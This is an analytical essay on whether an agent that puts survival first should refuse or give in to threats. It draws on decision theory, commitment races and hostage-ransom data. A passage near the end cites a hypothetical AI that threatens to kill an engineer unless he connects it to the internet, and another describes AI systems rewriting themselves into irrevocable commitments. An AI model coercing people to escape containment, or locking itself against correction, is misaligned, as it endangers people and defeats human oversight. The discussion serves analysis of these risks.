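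With a small budget and few steps left, the same agent may gamble. In one of the paper's examples, a player starts with $1 and chooses between two coins. The silver coin always pays $1, while the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal chances. Losing on the first toss costs the player only the $1 in hand, because the game then ends. Over three rounds, starting with gold gives an average final budget of about $6.88, compared with $6.50 for silver. Over ten rounds, starting with silver is better. Alice would start with silver in both games, since gold gives her a 50% chance of immediate ruin.

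The two agents would also respond differently to threats. Suppose the reward-maximising agent has $5 and one step left, and Bob demands $4. It can lose at most $5 by defying him, so it refuses unless the chance that he will shut it down is above 80%. A survival-first agent would pay to avoid a much smaller risk.

The researchers also gave the coin game to five language models. When told to think for as long as they needed, the three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose gold first in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game. When told to answer quickly, they chose silver even with three rounds. The other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose silver in both games. The researchers present this as a qualitative check, not a statistical result, and the game involved no threats.

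### How long the agent has to survive

The chances of ruin above cover all future time, and over a short period they are close to zero. If Alice pays Bob 10 of her 30 units, she has 20 left and can run out within 20 steps only if she loses every time, which has a chance of about 1 in 9 million. If she cares only about those 20 steps, paying is nearly safe, and she should refuse only if Bob's threat is almost certainly empty.

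If the yearly risk is constant, a survival-first agent cannot choose between policies by its chance of surviving for ever. Suppose n_R is 0.03, e is 50%, and conceding still carries a total yearly risk of 0.02. Over 50 years, Alice has a 47% chance of surviving threats if she refuses and a 37% chance if she concedes, but her chance of surviving for ever is zero either way. If she counted only that, she would regard the two policies as equally safe and choose between them by money. She would also be indifferent between a yearly risk of 1% and one of 90%. She needs either a stated period or another measure, such as her average time until death, which is about 67 years if she refuses and 50 if she concedes.

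The result changes if threats against a refuser become rarer over time. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* points out that halving the risk of nuclear war every year would never bring it to zero. That is true of each year's risk, but the total over all years can still be small. If Alice faces 0.04 threats in the first year, 0.02 in the second and so on, she can expect only 0.08 threats in total. With e at 50%, her chance of surviving all of them is exp(−0.04), or about 96%. If she concedes instead, and conceding still carries a constant yearly risk, her chance of surviving for ever is zero.

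Refusal may take years to become safer than conceding if her reputation starts weak. Suppose n_R is 0.4 in the first year and halves each year after that, while the yearly total for conceding stays at 0.02.

| Period | Chance of death if she concedes | Chance of death if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 18% |
| 10 years | 18% | 33% |
| 20 years | 33% | 33% |
| 50 years | 63% | 33% |

Even with the same priority and the same threats, Alice should concede if she wants to live through the next ten years but refuse if she wants to live through the next 50.

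Threats are unlikely to go on halving for ever, though. If strangers who have never heard of Alice's policy threaten her once every 1,000 years, her chance of surviving for ever is zero again, although it would take 2,000 years on average for one of them to kill her. The yearly risks may also depend on each other. The Strategist's article objects to comparing the risk of nuclear war to repeated coin tosses, because war was less likely in 1963 as a result of the Cuban missile crisis, which had made it more likely in 1962. In the same way, refusing a threat might discourage other threateners for several years, but this helps Alice only if she survives the refusal.

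### When the rates are unknown

Alice will rarely know n_R to two decimal places. Suppose she thinks refusal is equally likely to remove every threat or to leave 0.08 threats a year, and that the rate will stay constant. The average is 0.04, the break-even rate from the first example, so the two policies are almost equally safe over one year. Over 100 years, however, conceding gives her a 14% chance of survival, while refusing gives her about 51%, because there is a 50% chance that refusal removes every threat.

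Uncertainty about q can help conceding in the same way. If Alice thought paying was equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 0.4% risk each time, she would have a 51% chance of surviving 100 years by conceding. Over a long enough period, she should mostly look for the policy that is more likely to be completely safe, which she may be able to judge without knowing the exact rates.

Rules of caution designed for unknown risks often don't help Alice choose. According to *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to the public without near-certainty that it is safe. A rule like this would forbid both policies if applied to Alice's own death. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to reconcile with any trade-offs between catastrophic risks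 and ordinary goods. Alice already refuses to trade survival for anything else, so her difficulty is instead choosing between two risks of the same catastrophe.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, doesn't help either, because the worst outcome of both policies is death. In 1980 Kavka proposed a disaster avoidance principle for choices in which people cannot reliably estimate the chances or the harms. It recommends the option that is less likely to end in disaster. To apply it, Alice needs to know only which of n_R × e and n_C × q is larger.

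Kavka applied the principle to nuclear deterrence. In his account, a superpower must choose between a smaller risk of nuclear war, if it keeps its deterrent, and a greater risk of domination by its rival, if it doesn't. Nuclear war is the worse disaster, so maximin would favour giving up the deterrent. Kavka's principle favours keeping it, because that lowers the overall chance of disaster.

This reasoning could justify refusal for someone who regards a life under Bob's control as a disaster in itself. Suppose she has a 2% chance of death if she refuses, and a 1% chance of death plus a separate 30% chance of lifelong servitude if she concedes. Her chance of some disaster is then 2% if she refuses and 31% if she concedes, so the principle favours refusing. A survival-first Alice would concede, because servitude matters to her only if it shortens her life. McMahan (1986) describes a similar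 person, who thinks it better to be "red than dead" and so might accept a higher chance of Soviet domination in return for a lower chance of nuclear war.

For a survival-first agent, death is the only disaster, so Kavka's principle reduces to minimising the chance of death, using rough comparisons instead of numbers. If Alice can't tell which policy is more likely to kill her, she can't use the principle to choose between them. Nor can she choose whichever policy has smaller losses in other respects, because she doesn't know that the two risks of death are equal.

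## Whether threateners are deterred by refusal

The number of threats a refuser still receives, n_R, depends on how threateners react to her policy. The case for refusing assumes that Alice settles on a policy, Bob learns of it, and he then does what is best for him, which is to leave her alone. But Bob can settle on a policy too. He could resolve to threaten Alice whatever she has decided, and to kill her if she refuses, leaving her to choose the best response to his policy.

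### Policies that ignore the other side

Refusing every threat is an unconditional policy because it ignores how the threatener chose his policy. Threatening everyone who would be safer giving in, whatever they have resolved to do, is also unconditional. Under a conditional policy, Alice might refuse more often when Bob had accurately predicted her answer before threatening her, and less often when he hadn't tried to predict it.

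Alice prefers an unconditional policy because she hopes Bob will adapt to it, and Bob has the same reason to prefer one. If their positions are fully symmetric, the argument for Alice to refuse no matter what Bob does is also an argument for Bob to threaten no matter what Alice does.

DiGiovanni (2023) develops the objection for bargaining between advanced AI systems in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He considers the advice to commit to a fair demand and to reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that this policy prevents conflict only if nearly all capable agents adopt it or the other side chooses its policy in response, and he finds neither assumption plausible. Agents that accept the same decision theory may still model a situation differently or start from different beliefs about each other. An agent that avoids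 responding to the other side's policy for fear of exploitation can hardly be confident that the other side will respond to its own.

A commenter on the post suggests that an agent could see that its counterpart rejects high demands and ask for less. DiGiovanni answers that an agent committed to a high demand can reason the same way in reverse, expecting its counterpart to see the commitment and give in. He still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and objects only to arguments that treat this as certain.

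The table applies the objection to Alice. As before, Bob demands $100,000 and would lose $900,000 by killing her. Suppose that he always kills her if he has committed himself and she refuses, and that she has a 1% chance of dying if she pays.

| | Bob threatens her | Bob leaves her alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice refuses** | She dies and he loses $900,000 | Nothing happens |
| **Alice concedes** | She loses $100,000 and has a 1% chance of dying, and he gains $100,000 | Nothing happens |

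If Alice commits to refusing and Bob learns this before he decides, he has to choose between losing $900,000 and losing nothing, so he leaves her alone. If Bob commits first and Alice then picks the safest response, she has to choose between certain death and a 1% chance of it, so she pays. If both commit before learning what the other has done, they end up in the top left cell, and Alice dies.

Updateless decision theory, under which an agent keeps to the policy that looked best in advance, doesn't remove that last possibility. DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents who both disregard each other's demands are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. The more each agent expects the other to swerve, the more reason it has to drive straight, and nothing guarantees that their expectations match.

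Alice can work out how much of this danger she should accept. Let b be the chance that Bob has committed himself without considering her policy, and suppose that otherwise he learns her policy and threatens her only if she would concede. He then threatens a conceder for certain and a refuser with a chance of b, so by the break-even rule refusing is safer only if

b < q / e.

With e at 100% and q at 1%, Alice should refuse only if the chance that Bob has committed himself blindly is below 1%. Bob can take much bigger risks, because if he is wrong he loses money and his freedom, but not his life. If he cares only about his average gain, he will commit himself blindly whenever he thinks she is more than 90% likely to pay.

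### Commitment races

If the side that commits first wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger for agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's past malice produced their present options. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reputation at stake. A survival-first agent that judges each act separately is a coward in this sense, however large the demand.

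According to Kokotajlo, who commits "first" depends on what each agent has learned about the others by the time it chooses, not on clock time. Bob may commit a year after Alice and still come first, if he never heard of her policy and she learns of his before she decides.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions an argument that when only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor gains an advantage. The better predictor can see the other side's commitments, but the worse predictor cannot adapt to commitments it cannot see. The article finds no obvious winner when each side can read the other's source code and simulate it perfectly. The threatener might foresee a refusal and give up, or the target might foresee that the threatener will carry out the threat and give in.

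An agent in a hurry will also commit itself before it has thought things through. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for dividing the gains from a deal. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into a war over the difference. Something similar could happen if Alice swore never to pay under threat, Bob swore to kill anyone who didn't repay a debt, and they disagreed about whether she owed him money.

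People are partly protected by their inability to bind themselves. Kokotajlo had a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets. It would have gone badly if she could have made that commitment irrevocable. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad that he couldn't make binding commitments at the time. An AI system might be able to bind itself by altering its code. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

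Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that an agent can't avoid manipulation just by learning everything it can and then ignoring whatever would weaken its position. If its way of deciding what to ignore depends on everything it has learned, others can still influence it through what it learns, and if it doesn't, the agent has gained nothing by learning. So an agent has to trade off the benefits of information against the benefits of being hard to manipulate. Even thinking about what another agent might do gives it some information that it may later wish it didn't have.

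An updateless agent risks a lot on the beliefs it held when it stopped learning. Soto compares this to betting, where people who maximise their expected wealth tend to go broke sooner than those who use the Kelly rule, which limits the size of each bet. Agents that keep adapting to what they learn might likewise survive longer than updateless ones, though Soto adds that they might instead lose most of their resources to exploitation. That is a serious drawback for most agents, but a survival-first agent like Alice minds losing resources only when the loss endangers its life. The comparison therefore counts against refusal more for Alice than for almost any other agent.

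Some people expect superintelligent systems to solve all this easily, but Soto thinks it less likely than not that most of them would coordinate without falling into commitment races. He argues that as such systems learn more game theory, the other systems they deal with also become more complicated. The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an agent could resist influence just by not simulating its opponent until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. He now claims only that his solution might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from growing into a disaster.

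### Refusing to reward the commitment

Supporters of refusal reply that Bob gains nothing by committing himself first. If he did so because he expected Alice, or people in general, to give way, then giving way would reward him for it, so she refuses just as she would refuse an ordinary threat. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* argues that an agent gains from being able to respond to offers of mutually beneficial trade, but not from being able to respond to threats. An agent that does no better than a rock when threatened might as well ignore threats, as a rock does.

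This reply explains why a policy of refusal gives Bob no reason to commit himself, provided that he considers the policy first. It doesn't protect Alice if he has already committed himself on the strength of how most people behave. Suppose that 95% of his targets pay. He then gains an average of

0.95 × $100,000 − 0.05 × $900,000 = $50,000

from each threat, even if he kills every refuser. Alice's refusal costs him money, but he has already allowed for that loss.

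Bob would do better to identify the refusers and leave them alone, which would raise his average gain to $95,000 per person. He therefore has good reason to find out what Alice would do, as long as finding out is easy and he doesn't fear that more people might refuse if they knew he spared refusers. So the symmetry argument is strongest against Alice when Bob considers how others will respond to him as well as what he gains from her.

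Targets can also break the symmetry by cooperating. At these figures, Bob would lose money by threatening everyone if more than 10% of them refused, even if he couldn't tell who would refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that potential victims might promote resistance to extortion or form coalitions to punish threateners. But it warns that each can leave the work to the others, since they all benefit when threats become less profitable.

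A survival-first agent has a particularly strong reason to leave refusing to others. Suppose Bob has 100 targets and cannot tell which of them would refuse. If ten others would refuse, Alice's refusal makes his threats unprofitable, and she may be safer. If only two others would, he continues to threaten everyone and kills her. She can't refuse for the sake of the other 99, because she ranks her own survival above theirs. She would commit to refusing only if enough others already had, or if they could all commit at once.

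Threateners can cooperate too, so cooperation favours whichever side organises itself better. A gang whose members punish anyone who refuses one of them has a shared reputation for carrying out threats, much as a coalition has one for resisting them.

### Who else is watching

Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* gives a more specific reason why refusing may fail. He imagines an extortionist with 20 targets who needs to convince them that he is serious. The extortionist might even want one of them to resist, because carrying out his threat against that person would make the other 19 comply fully.

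Suppose Bob has 20 targets, each of whom could pay him $100,000. Before anyone has seen him kill, each of the others has a 40% chance of paying. After he has killed Alice, that rises to 95%. Killing her then brings him an additional

19 × 0.55 × $100,000 = $1,045,000,

which more than covers the $900,000 that it costs him. He gains $145,000 from her refusal, and he would threaten her even if he were certain that she would refuse. Replying to a comment, Armstrong uses this as his test of what counts as extortion, by asking whether it would pay to threaten a target known to be impossible to extort.

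He contrasts extortion with brinkmanship, in which a negotiator threatens to wreck a deal unless he gets better terms. A reputation for wrecking deals makes other partners avoid the negotiator or offer him less, so he gains much less from carrying out his threat. Victims of extortion can't avoid the extortionist by declining to do business with him.

The effect of an audience depends on how many threateners and targets there are.

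| Threateners | Targets | What refusing does, according to Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | Neither side has an audience, so the result depends on how credible each is to the other |
| One | Many | Punishing a refuser frightens the other targets, which makes extortion hard to resist |
| Many | One | Conceding invites more threats, and no threatener has other targets to impress |
| Many | Many | Both sides want a reputation, and several different outcomes can be stable |

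Alice's policy of refusing threats works best when she is the only person worth threatening. A coalition whose members all refuse has a similar advantage, because the threatener has no other targets to intimidate by punishing it. But if Alice is one of many unorganised targets of the same extortionist, announcing her refusal may lead him to punish her as a warning to the others.

She could keep her refusals secret, so that the others would learn nothing from her being killed. But other threateners wouldn't learn of a secret refusal either, so it would reduce n_R only if Bob could predict it by himself.

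### Boulders

The advice that Alice should refuse because of Bob's reason for committing himself assumes that she can tell what his reason was. Critics of the advice ask what she should do if a boulder rolls towards her car. Obviously she should swerve, and she should do the same for a charging animal that is too stupid to predict her. But if she gives way to anything that cannot respond to her policy, threateners have a reason to become unresponsive too, or at least to appear so.

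Defenders of refusal answer that her response should depend on why the boulder fell. If it came loose in the rain, it is a natural danger like the storm, so she swerves. If somebody released it because he expected drivers to swerve, she treats it as a threat. The same reasoning applies to an employee whose boss has sent him to make a demand he has no authority to discuss. Her policy should be directed at the boss, because he is the one who gains if she gives way.

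This distinction is sensible, but Alice may lack the information she needs to make it. Suppose Bob wants other drivers off a mountain road and sometimes releases boulders to make them turn back. A natural boulder also comes down towards Alice once every ten years on average. Whether or not Bob released the boulder, she has a 50% chance of dying if she drives on and a 1% chance if she turns back.

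If she cannot tell natural boulders from Bob's and always drives on, natural boulders kill her at a rate of 0.05 a year instead of 0.001. Each of Bob's boulders would add 0.01 to her risk of death if she turned back for it. So even if driving on stopped Bob completely, it would make her safer only if he had been releasing more than about five boulders a year.

Now suppose she recognises all of Bob's boulders but mistakes 5% of natural ones for his. Refusing then adds only about 0.0025 a year through her mistakes, because she still turns back for the other natural boulders. If refusing stopped Bob completely, it would be safer as long as he had been releasing more than one boulder every four years. She can therefore improve her safety more by learning to recognise disguised threats than by strengthening her resolve.

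Bob will try to prevent this by hiding his role. He has to leave some traces to collect money, but a demand that she stay off a road may need no contact at all. And if a real boulder is about to hit her, she may have no time to investigate who released it.

### What the number and order of commitments can change

Automatic contracts, such as blockchain programs, let people commit much more firmly than promises do. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study commitments that are irrevocable and can depend on what other people commit to. Alice could commit to refusing unless Bob's program contained certain terms, and Bob could commit to killing her unless her program contained certain others.

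One model represents a game as a tree of possible moves, and a commitment as a player's decision to cut some of their own branches before play begins. Players commit in a fixed order, and each can take account of earlier commitments and anticipate later ones.

One of their examples is very close to a death threat. A player holds a coin and can keep it or give it to the other player. If she keeps it, he can annihilate them both. If neither player can commit in advance, she keeps the coin, because he wouldn't annihilate himself after she kept it. If only he can commit, he commits to annihilating them both unless she gives him the coin, so she gives it to him.

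The order matters if both can commit, and going first generally helps. If he goes first, he can demand that she bind herself to hand over the coin. If she goes first, she can bind herself to keep it whatever he does, so he gains nothing by threatening annihilation. These two results match those in the table for Alice and Bob.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient to a given number of commitments if letting that many players commit, in any order, leaves its results unchanged. They prove that a game resilient to some number of commitments is also resilient to any smaller number. So if commitments make a threat possible among a few players, letting another player commit last cannot make the game resilient again.

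A third player can sometimes protect the target of a threat by committing before the threatener does. In another example, with Alice, Bob and Carol, letting only one player commit changes nothing. But if Bob commits first and Alice second, he can threaten a move that leads to her worst outcome unless she commits to a choice that suits him, and she complies. The threat works because Carol would choose that outcome if Bob made the move. Alice no longer has to fear the threat if Carol commits before Bob to choose something milder in that case, but it works again if Carol commits last.

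In Alice's situation, too, the police or her relatives may be able to make a threat ineffective, but only if they commit themselves before the threatener does. Being able to bind herself can also make Alice worse off, because in the three-player game Bob's threat is useful to him only if she can promise irrevocably to obey. A refusal policy she has already adopted is therefore more valuable than one she can adopt at any time.

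Checking whether a game is safe from such threats is feasible when the game has two players and both can see every move. The check is computationally hard in general for larger games, so the designers of a contract may not know that it can be used for extortion.

The proofs assume that players know each other's payoffs and correctly read every earlier commitment. Under those assumptions, nobody carries out the annihilation in the coin game, because the second player adapts to the first. The proofs describe what can happen when commitments are visible. Alice gets killed when two people commit without knowing about each other's commitments, and the proofs don't establish how often that will happen.

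### The threats that remain

Refusing has no effect on some threateners and may even attract others. Both kinds matter out of proportion to their numbers for an agent who puts survival first, because she will defy each of them.

Some threateners would leave a refuser alone, but they mistakenly think that Alice is bluffing, confuse her with someone else or underestimate the punishment for murder. Their number grows with the number of people who would threaten a conceder. If 100 people a year would like to extort her and 1% of them misjudge her, that adds one threat a year to n_R. These threateners may be less dangerous than others, since some will back down when they discover their mistake.

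Spiteful threateners want to hurt Alice or enjoy making her obey. If Bob intends to kill her whatever she does, he is equally dangerous under either policy, so he doesn't affect her choice. If he would kill her for refusing but spare her if she gave in, he counts against refusing, because her policy takes away nothing he wants and so doesn't deter him.

Punishment can deter people whose spite is weak. Landis and Schwartzbach describe an escrow contract, which holds a buyer's money until a sale is complete. The contract lets the seller force the buyer to lose his deposit. The seller gains nothing from this, but Landis and Schwartzbach assume that players will harm others when they lose nothing by it. In a second contract, an arbiter who sometimes makes mistakes might punish the seller, and that risk is enough to remove the motive. Punishment won't deter a person who would go to prison for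 the pleasure of killing Alice.

Other threateners cannot observe her policy. A mugger in a strange city knows nothing about her, and a group that sends the same demand to thousands of people has no reason to learn how she responds to threats. They threaten her equally often whether she concedes or refuses, so a refusal policy only makes those encounters deadlier. Publicizing the policy helps to the extent that they hear of it before they threaten her.

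The most troublesome threateners are those who punish refusal to discourage it, because they may threaten a refuser more often than a conceder. An extortionist with many other victims has a reason to punish refusal, as does a gang that wants to break up a coalition. Such threateners can also threaten Alice for adopting the policy at all. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with the sealed letters in which a British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. They imagine an enemy that learns what the letters contain and has ordered its own submarines to strike if the letters call for retaliation. A letter ordering retaliation would then cause the attack it was meant to prevent.

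The next table puts invented figures on each group. If Alice concedes, every threat carries a 1% chance of death.

| Threateners | Threats a year if she concedes | Threats a year if she refuses | Chance of death from each refusal | Fatal threats a year if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who avoid refusers, except by mistake | 9.8 | 0.02 | 50% | 0.01 |
| Those who cannot observe her policy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 |
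| Spiteful ones who spare those who pay | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.05 |
| Those who punish refusal | 0.05 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.10 |
| **Total** | **10** | **0.27** | | **0.21** |

Refusing removes more than 97% of the threats, but it gives Alice about a 19% chance of dying from one each year, compared with about 10% if she concedes. Mistaken threateners, who are the main concern in the literature on prediction, account for less than a twentieth of the danger. Without the people who punish refusal, the two policies would be almost equally safe, with 0.11 fatal threats a year if she refused and about 0.1 if she conceded. If she could also avoid spiteful threateners, refusing would be clearly safer.

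### A victim known to put survival first

Bob has to guess whether Alice will really refuse. If he knows that she puts staying alive above everything else, he may expect her to give in once she sees that he is serious. *Factors of extortion scenarios* predicts that threateners will choose the target they judge most vulnerable. In one of its scenarios, an AI system threatens to kill an engineer unless he connects it to the internet. The engineer doesn't want it to take over the world, but he cares much more about surviving. The article suggests that most people would probably give in if they hadn't prepared for such a situation.

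Suppose Alice and a proud neighbour both announce that they will never pay. Bob thinks there is a 70% chance that the neighbour would pay after all and a 95% chance that Alice would. Committing himself to a threat would lose him $200,000 on average if he threatened the neighbour, but gain him $50,000 on average if he threatened Alice. He therefore threatens Alice, and if she meant what she said, she dies and he loses $900,000.

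To deter the threatener, Alice has to bring his estimate of the chance that she will give in below 90%, or much lower if she is rich enough for him to demand millions. A wealthy agent known to fear death would need to give threateners exceptionally good evidence that it will defy a threat to kill it.

Conceding also becomes more dangerous when her priorities are known, because more people will threaten her in the expectation that she'll concede. Two of them may make incompatible demands, with one ordering her to leave town and the other to stay. She can't satisfy both, so q may come close to e. *Factors of extortion scenarios* tentatively suggests that such contests between extortionists work badly, since they make refusing everyone more attractive to the target.

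Bob's estimate depends on both what Alice wants and what he knows about how she makes decisions. If he assumes she judges each act separately, her fear of death encourages him to commit himself. If he knows she compares whole policies and has found refusal safer, the same fear gives him reason to expect her to refuse. So it is in her interest to hide her priorities unless she can also show how she reasons from them.

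## What hostage and ransom policies show

Alice's figures are invented, but governments face a real version of her choice when somebody kidnaps their citizens. The United States and the United Kingdom say publicly that they do not pay ransoms to terrorists. Several governments in continental Europe say the same, but journalists have often reported that they pay. If refusal deters kidnappers, they should take fewer Americans and Britons than they otherwise would. That might not mean fewer deaths, because captors may be more likely to kill a hostage when nobody will pay.

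Deterrence was not the original purpose of the American policy. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, traces it to a series of kidnappings of diplomats. When guerrillas seized the US ambassador to Brazil in 1969, Washington held the Brazilian government responsible for getting him back, and Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange. In March 1973 the Palestinian group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Sudan and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's killer. Asked about this by a reporter, President Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the news and murdered both men within hours, along with a Belgian official. Nixon's refusal became general American policy.

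### When a pledge never to negotiate deters

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, ask when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating. In their model, as Sandler and Arce (2003) describe it in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first decides how much to spend on security, which determines how likely an abduction is to fail. The hostage-takers then estimate their chances of seizing someone and of winning a concession, and attack if they expect to gain on average. If they take a hostage, the government learns who it is and decides whether to give in.

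The hostage-takers' decision can be written as an extension of Bob's profit condition. Let s be the chance that the abduction succeeds, p the chance that the government then concedes, and g what the hostage-takers gain if it does. Let k be what they gain from holding a hostage when the government refuses, and l what they lose if the abduction fails. They attack if

s × (p × g + (1 − p) × k) > (1 − s) × l.

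Bob loses c when he carries out a threat, so his k is −c, and he never threatens a known refuser. Terrorists may gain publicity even from a hostage nobody ransoms, which makes k positive. Suppose g is 100, k is 10 and l is 40. If the government concedes half the time, an attack is worthwhile when its chance of success is above about 42%. If the government always refuses, that chance must be above 80%, so the pledge deters attacks only if security stops at least one abduction in five. For a group that values martyrdom or attention, even a failed mission may bring some benefit, so l can also be negative. In that case, neither the pledge nor the security will deter the group.

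According to Sandler and Arce, the pledge works only if hostage-takers believe it, gain nothing except through concessions, and face enough security to make abductions fail. The government must also know beforehand how much harm refusing will do. They consider all these assumptions doubtful in practice. A government learns how much harm refusing will do only when it learns who the hostage is, and it may break its word if the hostage matters enough. The Reagan administration traded arms for hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974. Sandler and Arce suggest that a government would need something like a constitutional amendment, or a severe punishment for giving in, to remove the temptation.

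Alice at least knows in advance what she could lose by refusing, because she is always the hostage. But that also means she faces the strongest temptation to give in every time, whereas a government faces it only when someone seizes an unusually important person.

### Whether refusal means fewer kidnappings

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested whether successful demands lead to more kidnappings. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, the European Union without the United Kingdom, and ten countries that reportedly pay ransoms, eight of which are also in the EU group. They modelled kidnappings as random events whose average rate could jump at dates estimated from the data. This let them estimate how much concessions raised the rate of later kidnappings.

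For 2001 to 2013, they found that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the range was 26% to 57%. If conceding raises the number by 87%, a country that concedes has 187 kidnappings for every 100 it would have had by refusing, so refusing prevents 87 of the 187, or about 47%. If conceding raises the number by only 26%, refusing prevents about 21%.

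Jenkins gives the study's figures for how often kidnappers won a concession. The study did not compare countries that always pay with countries that never do.

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

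The study recorded concessions in fewer than a quarter of cases, even for the ten governments reported to pay. The American figures probably include concessions by other governments, as well as the secret arms sales of the 1980s. A government that always conceded might attract many more kidnappers than these governments did, and a no-concessions policy that was never broken might deter many more.

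Jenkins has other doubts about the study. After 2001, al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. The study also assumes that kidnappers know a victim's nationality before they strike. And a group growing stronger may kidnap more people and win more concessions without the concessions causing the additional kidnappings.

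New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) uses a simpler comparison and reaches a different conclusion. The think tank compiled a database of 1,185 Westerners from 32 countries taken hostage by terrorists, militants or pirates since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. It found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It attributes kidnappings mainly to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

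The raw totals don't show how many citizens of each country were in danger. The United States has about five times as many people as France, and population doesn't show how many aid workers, journalists and contractors each had in Iraq. The British, French and Italian figures are easier to compare because the countries have roughly similar populations. Britain refused to pay ransoms and the other two reportedly paid, yet the three totals are within 11 of each other. If refusal had prevented nearly half of the kidnappings, the British total should have been much lower, unless far more Britons were in dangerous places.

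*Held Hostage*, a study by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, covers Westerners whom jihadist groups kidnapped between 2001 and 2015. Jenkins reports that it found little sign that these groups chose victims by nationality. Many victims seem to have been taken because they happened to be there. The study found no discernible rise in kidnappings of French citizens, although the press often accused France of paying ransoms. But some American officials have claimed that kidnappers avoid Americans because they expect no ransom. The Council on Foreign Relations repeats this claim but calls the evidence for it largely anecdotal.

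Jenkins looked at the American record over a longer period. The Global Terrorism Database, maintained at the University of Maryland, lists 356 kidnappings of US nationals between 1970 and 2016.

| Period | Recorded kidnappings of US nationals |
|---|---|
| 1970–1979 | 78 |
| 1980–1989 | 66 |
| 1990–1999 (1993 missing) | 118 |
| 2000–2009 | 48 |
| 2010–2016 | 46 |

The declared policy was the same in the last four periods, but the total rose by almost 80% from the 1980s to the 1990s and then fell by more than half. Kidnappings in Colombia dominated the 1990s, while most of those in the following decade were in Iraq and Afghanistan. There were about eight cases a year on average, so shifts of this size could easily hide a moderate effect of the policy.

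Many of the kidnappers had no reason to care about American policy, and an agent that refuses all threats would still face threats like theirs. Remote tribal groups or lone individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings. Unknown perpetrators carried out another 118, and Jenkins thinks most were criminal gangs who would take money from a family or an employer. The US government discourages such payments but doesn't prevent them. Terrorists may also direct their demands at another government, or want a hostage as a shield against bombing.

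Jenkins thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is somewhat stronger than the evidence that refusing them deters it. Between September 1969 and December 1970, kidnappers in Brazil demanded 15 prisoners for the American ambassador, then 40 for the German and 70 for the Swiss, and the government met the demands. For Alice, evidence that conceding attracts threats supports refusing, because she only needs to know how n_R compares with n_C. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused to negotiate.

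In Argentina, the government refused kidnappers' demands while companies paid, so guerrillas switched from kidnapping officials to kidnapping executives, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A government that wants fewer kidnappings gains little if the kidnappers choose other victims. A survival-first agent would be satisfied with this result, because it cares only whether it is the victim.

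In all three countries, kidnappings had declined by the mid-1970s, whatever the government's policy on concessions. Jenkins attributes this to the suppression of the guerrilla groups, though he doesn't endorse the brutal methods involved. In the United States, families routinely pay kidnappers, but kidnapping for ransom is uncommon because the police usually catch those responsible. Italy and Colombia banned ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect. An agent that concedes can therefore receive few threats if threateners expect to be caught. Alice might do better to pay Bob and help the police find him afterwards, although that would give him more reason to silence her.

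### Whether refusal means fewer deaths

The evidence on what happens to hostages after capture is much less divided. In New America's database, captors murdered 90 hostages, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons. They murdered about 18% of the American hostages and 10% of the British ones, compared with about 4% of all others. Among hostages of jihadist groups, 81% of those from European Union countries other than the United Kingdom went free, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans.

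These differences could arise because more violent groups captured the Americans. Comparing hostages of the same group in the same country avoids much of this problem. The Islamic State (ISIS) held four Americans in Syria. It murdered three, and the fourth died in captivity. It also held 16 continental Europeans and released 14.

CTC found a similar gap in execution rates. Jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages, 32% of the British ones and 12% of Western hostages other than Americans.

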